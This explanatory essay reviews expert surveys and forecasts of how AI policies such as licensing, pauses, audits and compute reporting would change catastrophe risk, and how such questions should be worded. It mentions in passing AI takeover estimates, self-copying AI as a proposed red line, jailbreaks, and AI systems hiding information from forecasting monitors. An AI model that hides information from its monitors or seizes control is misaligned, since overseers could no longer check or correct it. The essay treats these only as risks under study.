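# Expert Estimates of How AI Policies Would Change the Risk of Catastrophe

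## What does it mean to estimate a policy's effect on AI risk?

To estimate a policy's effect on AI risk is to judge how much a measure, such as a licensing law or a pause in development, would change the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists in late 2025, each of whom rated only the risks they knew about. One risk was "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI that is good at such things as deception, weapons design or cyberattack. On average, the specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from this risk over the next five years at 21.5% if governments and companies added no new safeguards, and at about 12% if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against AI risks.

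A policy-conditional estimate is the probability of catastrophe with the policy in force. It means little without the baseline, which is the probability without the policy, because the policy's estimated effect is the difference between the two.

Researchers can state that gap as an absolute or a relative reduction. Suppose one researcher thinks the risk is 20% without a licensing law and 12% with one. The absolute reduction is 8 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 40%, because 8 is 40% of 20. A colleague who expects the same law to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.6% also has a relative reduction of 40%, but an absolute reduction of only 0.4 percentage points. The two agree on what share of the risk the law would remove but disagree on how large the risk is without it. A higher baseline leaves more headroom, or room for the risk to fall. Anyone weighing the law against its costs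 needs the absolute figure.

Many published risk figures are neither a baseline nor a policy-conditional estimate. A forecaster who answers the plain question "how likely is an AI catastrophe?" has to allow for the chance that governments will act. In symbols, with the bar read as "given":

P(catastrophe) = P(law) × P(catastrophe | law) + P(no law) × P(catastrophe | no law)

If the first researcher above thinks the licensing law has an even chance of passing, their overall estimate of the risk is 16%, halfway between 12% with the law and 20% without it. Someone who mistook that 16% for the baseline would conclude that the law lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, when the researcher believes it lowers it by 8. Subtracting 12% from 20% gives the law's own effect only if the question rules out other differences between a world that passes such a law and one that does not.

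Estimates also differ in the harm they cover, so a 10% risk in one can be a very different claim from a 10% risk in another. Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic such harms as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democratic institutions. Other researchers have used 100,000 deaths, the death of a tenth of humanity, extinction, or AI systems seizing control from people.

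### The measures

Licensing would require developers to get a government permit before training or releasing a model above a certain size or capability. Compute reporting would require developers or data centres to tell a government about very large training runs, the computing work that produces new models. A pause would stop the development of more capable systems for a fixed time or until developers met a safety condition. Evaluation mandates would require tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's release, sometimes by outside auditors. Open-weight restrictions would bar developers from publishing certain models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards.

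### Four ways of asking

Some surveys ask experts whether they agree that a policy would reduce risk, without asking for probabilities. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 experts how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, from disruption of critical sectors to chemical, biological and nuclear harm. Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% agreed that independent audits before release would do so. An expert could agree whether they thought audits would remove a tenth of the risk or most of it, so 87% agreement is compatible with a small effect. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. This format lets respondents assess dozens of specific measures in one sitting,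 which would be much harder if they had to give a pair of probabilities for each.

In a Delphi study, anonymous experts answer in several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for business as usual and once for a world with mitigations. After each of the first two rounds, the researchers sent the experts histograms of the group's answers and the written explanations with names removed. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts who misread a definition can correct their answers in a later round, and anonymity gives junior participants less reason to defer to famous ones.

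Researchers can ask a Delphi panel any sort of question, including how much its members agree with a statement, so the panel's value as evidence about policy depends on the questions. In this study, the researchers described the mitigation scenario in one short sentence because they worried that details such as a share of GDP would anchor experts on numbers whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have pictured different sets of policies. They also did not ask which mitigations would work, so the fall from 21.5% to about 12% is an estimate of what effort in general would achieve and cannot be divided among licensing, audits and other measures.

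Conditional forecasts specify the policy more exactly. The forecaster estimates the probability of an outcome assuming that a stated event has happened, then again under a different assumption. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for such estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. According to a summary memo from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.25% when the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies had protected their models against jailbreaking (using prompts to get round a model's safety rules) and that the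 law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

The effect of the safeguards should be measured from 1.25%, the risk in a world with the AI capability but without the safeguards, rather than from the 0.3% that the memo calls the "baseline." Taking the medians at face value, the safeguards reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points, a relative reduction of 68%.

The same technique can be applied to a long list of possible events. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used it in *Conditional Trees* to study the risk that AI causes human extinction before 2100. They interviewed experts about what would change their minds and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They then asked eight superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments) how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the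 event did or did not occur. When the event is a policy, this gives both of the conditional probabilities that a policy estimate needs. The researchers called the tasks unusually difficult because they involved very low probabilities and distant dates, and people had to make the forecasts very quickly.

Some researchers publish their own estimates. Greenblatt (2025), who works on AI safety, estimated the risk that AI systems take over under plans with different levels of effort. He put the risk at 7% under Plan A, in which strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work, and at 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. An individual can describe each plan at greater length than a questionnaire would allow and can keep the assumptions consistent across plans. But the estimates are one person's view, and they don't show how many informed people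 would agree.

Individuals also often give only one of the two numbers. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cited a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if countries adopted an international plan that let each verify what the others' AI projects were doing. That is an estimate of the risk that would remain under the plan. Working out how much risk the plan would remove also requires an estimate of the risk without it.

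### How far apart the starting points lie

The most detailed comparison of starting points comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some superforecasters and others experts on risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, they made forecasts, wrote rationales and refined both in teams, with prizes for good rationales. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for distant dates. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer they came.

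These medians come from the institute's report with Rose Hadshar on the AI questions. Catastrophe here means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome | Group (number answering) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
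| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The median expert estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. If both groups believed that a policy would cut the risk by 40%, the experts would expect a reduction of 1.2 percentage points and the superforecasters about 0.15 points. Two people can therefore agree on the percentage by which a policy would cut the risk and still disagree about whether it is worth a large economic sacrifice.

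Strictly, none of these medians is a baseline for a world without new policy. The tournament's questions did not specify what governments would do, and one argument that teams recorded for lower risk was that regulation would succeed in reducing it. Some forecasters had already factored in policies whose effect a later researcher might want to measure.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did little to change either group's forecasts, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates. Among the fifth of AI experts who were best at this, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, below the median for all superforecasters, but that fifth consisted of five people. The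 two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so short-run results have not settled which group deserves more trust.

The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT's release, so its estimates are now dated. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer ones from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveyed in May and June 2026. The outcome was close to the XPT's: an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put its probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and leaves AI a capable assistant to human workers, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. XPT participants' estimates also rose in a follow-up survey when they were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI cheap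 and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, arrives by 2070. The median for extinction by 2100 went from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. So one respondent can have several baseline estimates of risk, depending on how fast they assume AI will advance.

Individual estimates vary even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a machine learning pioneer who considers it effectively zero. On LeCun's estimate, the risk is already too low for any policy to reduce it meaningfully.

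### How rarely anyone has asked directly

Research on policy effects has lagged well behind research on the size of the risk. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a podcast interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger said that people in policy debates assume the risks are large enough to matter but hardly ever state the probability they start from. He compared this with inflation, where economists have surveyed forecasters' expectations since the 1960s, and hoped that future work would also track what effects people expect particular policies to have.

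There are still few direct estimates that name a policy, specify a catastrophe and give its probability with and without the policy. Much of the other evidence measures something related, and some of it concerns events that could lead to a catastrophe. In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop with about 20 participants. They identified developments that would signal that a dangerous scenario was under way, looked for US government policies and agreements between laboratories that might affect them, and made forecasts. Only five or six people answered each question.

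Other forecasts concern whether a policy will happen. In the 2026 panel survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This is an estimate of P(law) in the formula above, and it doesn't measure how such a restriction would change the risk.

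## What must a question specify for its answers to be comparable?

Two experts can both answer yes to "Would licensing reduce AI risk?" while thinking of different policies and different risks. One may have in mind an American law that keeps a careless company from releasing a dangerous model next year, and the other a worldwide permit system that makes extinction less likely by 2100. If they gave probabilities instead, those wouldn't be comparable either. The question has to specify what counts as a catastrophe and by when, what happens without the policy, what the policy requires, and how well governments enforce it. It also has to specify how the policy came into force, because the circumstances that lead a government to adopt a policy can affect the risk too.

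### The outcome and the deadline

The deadline alone can change an answer tenfold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel survey, the median expert, assuming rapid AI progress, put the risk that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Halving the risk would therefore lower it by half a percentage point for the 2030 deadline and by five points for 2100.

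Estimates can also be harder to compare when the definition of catastrophe combines several kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues used such a definition and acknowledge that its thresholds may not be equally severe, since a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They add that some experts may have focused on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easy to quantify. Licensing might do a lot to prevent a mass-casualty attack but little to prevent $100 billion in losses, so experts who agreed about licensing could still give different estimates if they focused on different harms.

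A first revision of the licensing question therefore specifies one harm and one date: "By how much would licensing change the probability that, before the end of 2050, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years?"

### The baseline

"Without licensing" can mean a world with no new AI policy, or one with whatever other policies the respondent expects. Saeri and colleagues used a "business as usual" baseline with no new AI policy.

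The choice of baseline can substantially change how much a policy appears to reduce risk. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 20% with no new policy, 12% with licensing alone, 14% with mandatory testing alone and 11% with both. Licensing lowers the risk by 8 percentage points if nothing else changes, but by only 3 if governments are going to require testing anyway. Both figures are legitimate, but a legislator who expects a testing law to pass needs the 3-point one.

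*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) words its policy questions in a way that surveys about catastrophe could also use. It asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public about six policies, including retraining grants and a universal basic income. Participants forecast economic growth and the share of adults in the labour force if the United States implemented none of the six by the end of 2026, and then if it implemented exactly one. That wording keeps respondents from bundling the policies together. But it doesn't rule out policies adopted after 2026, so a respondent forecasting to 2050 could imagine Congress passing a basic income in 2035 even in the scenario meant to have none.

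### What the policy requires

Short descriptions often leave out details that determine how much a policy would do. Uuk and colleagues asked experts about 27 measures, one of which was registering training runs "above a certain size" with "an appropriate state actor". Their survey covered models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. But the description of the measure gave no size. An expert who imagined a low threshold was rating a register of many more training runs than an expert who imagined a high one.

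A question must also name the countries that would adopt the policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's memo on biological risk describes a rule that "major economies" would impose on companies selling synthetic DNA, but readers have to decide for themselves whether Brazil or Indonesia counts. For licensing, the list of countries determines how easily a developer could escape the law by training its models elsewhere. The start date matters because a law that takes effect in 2030 cannot prevent a disaster in 2029.

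A single word in a question can change which events count. The institute's panel question about government restrictions on AI releases covered only a system's initial public release. In June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released them. Someone who took the question to be about government intervention in general would have thought the order settled it.

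A question must specify whether respondents should assume that enforcement works, as Uuk and colleagues told them to, or allow for the evasion they expect. The first instruction produces a best-case estimate. For example, a respondent might think that licensing would remove 40% of the risk with full compliance, but that secret training runs and weak inspections would halve that benefit. Their estimate would be 40% under the first instruction and 20% under the second. An average of answers from people who made different assumptions would not estimate the policy's effect under either one.

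### "Given that the policy is adopted" and "if we made it happen"

A government might pass a licensing law because an AI system had just caused a disaster, in which case the law's passage would be a sign that AI was dangerous. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules, and many respondents in the economic survey thought that rapid AI progress would make new policies more likely.

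The probability of catastrophe given a policy can mean two things. If C stands for catastrophe, P(C | policy) is the probability of catastrophe in the worlds where governments adopt the policy. P(C | do(policy)) is the probability of catastrophe if someone intervened from outside to put the policy in force and left everything that came before it unchanged. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. A person deciding whether to support a law needs the second probability.

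An invented example shows how much the two can differ. There are 1,000 equally likely futures. In 200 of them AI is dangerous, with a 40% risk of catastrophe, and in the other 800 it is safer, with a 4% risk. A licensing law would halve the risk in either case. But governments act mostly when they are frightened, so they pass the law in 150 of the dangerous futures and only 50 of the safer ones.

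| Kind of future | Number | Risk of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, with the law | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| Safer, with the law | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Dangerous, without the law | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Safer, without the law | 750 | 4% | 30 |

Catastrophe occurs in 31 of the 200 futures with the law, so P(C | policy) is 15.5%. It occurs in 50 of the 800 futures without the law, or 6.25%. Anyone comparing these two figures would conclude that licensing more than doubles the risk.

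We can find the law's effect by comparing the risk when all 1,000 futures have the law with the risk when none do. With the law, catastrophe occurs in 40 of the dangerous futures and 16 of the safer ones, so P(C | do(policy)) is 5.6%. Without it, catastrophe occurs in 80 of the dangerous futures and 32 of the safer ones, or 11.2% of all futures. The law halves the risk, as the example assumed.

The two calculations use the same risks and differ only in how much weight they give to the dangerous futures:

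P(C | policy) = 75% × 20% + 25% × 2% = 15.5%

P(C | do(policy)) = 20% × 20% + 80% × 2% = 5.6%

Dangerous futures make up 75% of those in which the law passes, but only 20% of all futures.

The distortion can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose an international treaty has no effect on risk, and governments are as likely to be cooperative as hostile. The risk is 5% if they cooperate and 20% if they don't, and they sign the treaty in 80% of the cooperative futures and 20% of the hostile ones. The risk is then 8% in the futures with a treaty and 17% in those without, so the treaty appears to cut the risk by more than half.

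Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, have run into this problem. During the 2004 US presidential campaign, share prices and the odds of George W. Bush's re-election moved together so closely that several commentators inferred that a Bush victory would raise the S&P 500 index by about 20%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets*, point out that bad economic news had been lowering both. On election night, exit polls and then actual results moved the odds without giving traders any new information about the economy. Share price moves that night implied an effect of 2.5% to 4%.

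A conditional market, which refunds all bets if the condition isn't met, has the same weakness. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight discusses a 2022 market that gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and an implied 5.4% chance if it didn't. The gap might reflect the danger of NATO and Russian aircraft clashing. It might also reflect that a declaration would suggest NATO's leaders were aggressive enough to take other dangerous steps.

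Choosing the policy by lottery would remove the problem, because a random choice carries no information about the world, but governments are unlikely to decide AI licensing that way. Dynomight also considers measuring the outcome well after the decision. The outcome then could not have caused the policy, but a hidden common cause could still affect both. The economist Robin Hanson suggests a market that takes effect only if a vote is nearly tied, so that chance largely decides the result.

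Survey researchers have an easier remedy. They don't have to pay out on what happens, so they can simply ask about the intervention. Karger and colleagues told participants to estimate each policy's effect in isolation and to set aside the political or other conditions under which it might be adopted. They asked separately how likely the policy was to be implemented, which gave respondents another place to record that belief. People may not be able to follow such an instruction fully, particularly when they can imagine the policy passing only in alarming circumstances.

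### What to hold constant

In the licensing example, asking separately about dangerous and safer futures would also have given the right answer, since the law halves the risk in each. Researchers can split a question this way by any circumstance that exists before the policy and affects both its adoption and the risk. They should not split it by the policy's own consequences. A licensing law might reduce risk mainly by slowing AI development, and a respondent told to assume rapid progress whether or not the law passes would have to ignore that benefit.

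The biological risk study fixed AI's capabilities and then asked about safeguards. That design suits a rule on DNA sales, which would hardly affect how capable AI becomes, but not a pause, which is meant to slow AI development. Karger and colleagues had the same problem when they asked about a proposed "Manhattan Project for AI", a federal programme that would spend about 0.4% of GDP a year to speed up AI development. Some of their questions assumed rapid progress with and without the programme, which left out its main purpose of making progress faster. So they also asked how the programme would change the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress.

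With these choices made, the vague question about licensing might become:

> Suppose that a US law takes effect on 1 January 2028, requiring a federal licence for any AI training run that uses more than 10^27 computing operations and either takes place in the United States or is paid for by a US company. The regulator can refuse a licence if independent tests find dangerous capabilities. The bill passed by one vote, for reasons unconnected with AI. Allow for whatever evasion you expect. What is the probability that, before the end of 2050, more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period in a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI? What would the probability be if the bill had failed by one vote and the United States had adopted no licensing law before 2051? Assume that the two cases are identical until the vote, and that other policies and events then develop as you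 would expect.

The threshold and the dates are arbitrary, but all respondents must use the same ones for their answers to be comparable. The one-vote margin, an idea borrowed from Hanson, is meant to keep respondents from treating the law's passage as a sign of danger.

### Forecasts that trigger regulation

Precise wording matters even more when a forecast has legal force. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the Yale economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that regulators act on forecasts of disaster instead of waiting for tests to reveal a dangerous capability. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models with read-only access to the leading developers' code, training runs and research notes. Each model would estimate the probability of events such as a biological disaster over the next one, three, six and twelve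 months if the developer carried on as planned. A high enough probability would trigger a pause and a human audit. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a set period.

Abaluck wants these forecasts to be as exact as contracts on betting exchanges, and lists five things each forecast must specify. Abaluck's example is about a hypothetical future model, GPT-7.

| What the forecast fixes | Abaluck's example |
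|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives outside developers general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse |
| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least one million people |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place | Anywhere in the world |
| AI's causal role | Access to GPT-7 was necessary for the incident or contributed substantially to it |

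Even with this wording, forecasters could read the condition as evidence. They might infer that OpenAI omitted the safeguards because its own tests had found GPT-7 poor at biology, or because it was rushing to beat a competitor. The probability is therefore a poor guide to what the safeguards themselves would achieve, and Abaluck doesn't offer it as one. Abaluck intends the forecasts to show that some action is needed, but not which action. Abaluck writes that forecasts of how the risk changes under particular regulations would in principle be better for making decisions, but would depend heavily on the regulations' details.

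Making the forecast conditional does keep the action it prompts from making it look wrong. If a plain forecast of disaster led regulators to stop a release, the disaster would not happen and the forecast would seem mistaken. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that prompts governments to impose social distancing, which then keeps cases down. Abaluck's forecasts apply only if the release goes ahead, so stopping it would leave them untested rather than wrong, and nobody would learn whether the pause had been necessary.

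Abaluck would have the models forecast events more common than disasters, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents, and would require a comparison with human forecasters before regulators relied on them. Skill at predicting release dates may not carry over to disasters. Abaluck found that the best language models of 2025–26 were about level with the median member of the public on a public forecasting benchmark, and behind superforecasters. Developers, or the AI systems themselves, might hide information from the forecasting models, so Abaluck proposes audits and heavy penalties. The proposal does not set the probability that would trigger a pause, although Abaluck considers a risk of extinction above 10% within a year clear grounds for immediate action.

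### How much detail to give

The revised licensing question is more than a hundred words longer than the original, and the added detail has drawbacks. Saeri and colleagues described "pragmatic mitigations" in one sentence, which was meant to avoid anchoring but let experts imagine different policies. Karger and colleagues instead specified a basic income that pays every adult citizen $1,000 a month and is funded by a 15% value-added tax. Economists who disliked the policy cited the tax as well as the weaker incentive to work. Their forecasts are about that package, and someone who wanted to fund a basic income another way could not simply reuse them.

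A policy described in detail may also have little chance of being adopted. The median economist in the same survey gave the basic income and a federal job guarantee less than a 1% chance of implementation by the end of 2026, and the most likely of the six policies only 15%. An estimate of an unlikely policy's effect can still be right, but the law that eventually passes may have a higher threshold, a smaller budget and more exemptions than the one respondents judged, and the estimate gives little guidance on how much those changes matter. Detailed surveys also take a lot of busy people's time. This one, which covered much more than the six policies, took eight hours on average, and 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed it.

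Other fields have ways to get some of the benefits of both approaches. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a method used in conservation and biosecurity. IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. The method adds a discussion led by a facilitator between the two rounds of a Delphi study, and the organisers average the second-round answers. The experts use the discussion to share evidence and find out where they have read the question differently, and they don't have to agree at the end.

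The guide recommends that questions specify the time, place, units and any other conditions, and that at least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, check the drafts for ambiguity. Experts can anchor on figures in background material, even irrelevant ones, so the guide advises organisers to hold that material back until after the first round. It also advises asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, so that experts consider the extremes first. A licensing survey would have to state the legal terms from the start, but it could leave earlier risk estimates and predictions of the law's success until the discussion.

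In one exercise in the guide, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one answered 0.5 or less, and the outlier pulled the first-round average up to 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, likewise found that discussion helped remove ambiguity and improved both individual and group judgements.

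AI researchers have begun to adopt the method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses it to estimate how much language models add to particular steps in a risk scenario, such as the number of people who attempt an attack. Experts can more easily draw on what they know when a question covers a single step rather than catastrophe as a whole. Researchers then have to calculate a policy's effect on the overall risk from the answers, so the result depends on whether they have included the steps that the policy would change.

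## Which measures do experts endorse?

Most researchers who survey experts on AI policy ask them to rate, on a short scale, whether a measure is a good idea or would work, which is a much simpler question than the licensing one above. Experts endorse nearly every measure when asked what AI companies ought to do, and independent audits come close to the top. But 24 American experts who considered which laws and policies were desirable and feasible were much less enthusiastic, and mandatory audits came out among the least promising.

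### What AI companies should do

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, of whom 51 responded. Those who agreed to be named included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord and several researchers at Google DeepMind. The survey took place in April and May 2023, before the European Union adopted its AI Act, so the results reflect early opinion.

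Survey respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2), or said that they didn't know. The survey defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The labs were companies trying to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, plus Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes.

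On average, the experts agreed with all 50 statements. The mean score was 1.39, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings were disagreements. Ninety-eight percent of respondents agreed with each of seven practices, including risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits. The table paraphrases some of the statements.

| AGI labs should… | Mean score |
|---|---|
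| assess the risks of powerful models before deploying them | 1.9 |
| test their models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models | 1.8 |
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| open-source powerful models only if they can show that this is safe enough | 1.3 |
| register large training runs with an appropriate state actor | 1.1 |
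| notify state actors before deploying powerful models | 0.9 |
| avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones | 0.6 |
| notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 0.4 |

All of these except the last won a majority. The most disputed measure was avoiding sudden jumps in capability, which 16.2% opposed. 15.4% opposed letting researchers from rival labs scrutinise models before deployment, and 13.7%, or seven of the 51, opposed the limit on open-sourcing.

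That limit was mild. *New Survey*, a summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the full wording, which lets labs open-source a powerful model if they "can demonstrate that it is sufficiently safe to do so". Experts could agree with this statement whether they thought almost every open release would pass such a test or almost none would. The score of 1.3 therefore gives little idea of how many models they wanted to keep closed.

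The statement on pausing similarly left each respondent to decide what counted as "sufficiently dangerous". It covered only a company halting work on its own dangerous model, and the survey had no statement about a government order to stop the whole industry. Company employees gave the pause a mean score of 1.4 and other respondents gave it 1.9, but the difference was not statistically significant.

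Low scores can also come from unclear wording. The researchers deliberately did not specify which "state actor" should register training runs, and they suspect this lowered the score. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a set of procedures for handling risks across an organisation. The researchers concluded that they should have explained the idea better.

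Employees of AI companies were the most supportive group, with a mean score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. One possible reason is that the researchers took some of the statements from what the companies were already doing or had said they would do. Employees were less supportive than academics of notifying state actors before deployment, scoring it 0.5 compared with 1.5. But the comparison is based on 25 company respondents and 13 academics, and no difference between the groups on any individual statement was statistically significant.

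The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, later arranged two evaluations of the paper. Both evaluators rated it highly (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). However, *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warned that safety-minded people may have been over-represented, and that abstract agreement with a practice is hard to interpret as support for implementing it.

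Both criticisms are fair, and the researchers anticipated them. They chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge that they probably favoured people they knew. They also think respondents would have agreed less if the statements had specified how to carry out each practice. The 98% agreement on audits is good evidence that specialists who already took these risks seriously liked the general idea, but much weaker evidence about AI researchers as a whole or about any particular auditing scheme.

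### Which measures would be effective

Uuk and colleagues came closer to asking about risk in 2024, when they surveyed experts on whether 27 measures would be effective. Their respondents included specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Three measures each had the support of more than 60% of the experts against each of the four risks: third-party audits before deployment, risk assessments before deployment, and a combination of reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. Respondents also considered a broad range of the other measures effective and technically feasible, although some of this may be due to a halo effect, in which general approval of regulation raises every rating.

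These answers are more useful for judging policy than those from 2023, because they concern what a measure would achieve. But they apply only to a favourable case. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that each measure would be legally binding and well enforced, even if they expected a weak law and an underfunded regulator. "Technically feasible" is also a narrow test, because an audit can pass it even in a country whose legislature does not intend to require one.

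### When development should stop

Audits and tests reduce risk only if someone acts on the results. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts what should trigger action and what the action should be. The team came from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They invited 379 people, most of whom belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 of them rated up to 98 statements on the same five-point scale. Questions were optional, and some participants dropped out before the end.

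The researchers defined a threshold as a level, set in advance, above which a system needs extra safeguards. They based capability thresholds on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. A red line marked a capability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. For example, scientists have proposed a red line for AI systems that can copy themselves without explicit human approval.

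| Statement about pausing | Mean score |
|---|---|
| If a model crosses a red line, the company should pause development and deployment until it no longer does | 1.27 |
| Red lines should determine whether development pauses | 0.93 |
| If a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place, it should pause development and deployment | 0.83 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses | 0.50 |

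The high score for pausing at a red line is not very surprising, because a red line is defined as an unacceptable capability. Experts were less sure about capability thresholds, where a company might be able to add safeguards and continue. The statement that scored 0.50 was the second most divisive of the 98, and more than a fifth of experts neither agreed nor disagreed with it. As in 2023, the statements about what to do once a model crosses a line were about a company pausing its own work.

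Experts were most divided on the statement that some thresholds should use training compute (0.28). They were more willing to use compute to select systems for closer examination (0.68), and they firmly agreed that it should not be used alone to determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20). In a public consultation the researchers ran alongside the survey, 25 of the 45 participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Some also worried that more efficient training methods would soon make any fixed compute threshold obsolete.

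Respondents also differed by sector on compute thresholds. Those in the private sector gave a mean score of −0.17 to using the thresholds to choose systems for further scrutiny, while everyone else gave it 0.79. Private-sector respondents also tended to reject separate thresholds for open-weight models, with a mean of −0.42 compared with 0.52 for everyone else. These results matter for compute reporting and limits on open weights, two of the policies that governments have discussed most. Respondents to the 2023 survey broadly supported loosely worded versions of both.

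Some proposals in Schuett, Choi and colleagues' thresholds survey drew opposition. Letting AI companies set thresholds on their own had a mean score of −1.43, and letting governments alone set them had a mean of −0.42. No practice in the 2023 survey had a negative mean. This is probably partly because the thresholds survey included rival answers to the same question, so a respondent who wanted a panel of different groups to set thresholds had to reject the alternatives. In the 2023 survey, respondents could agree with all 50 practices without contradicting themselves.

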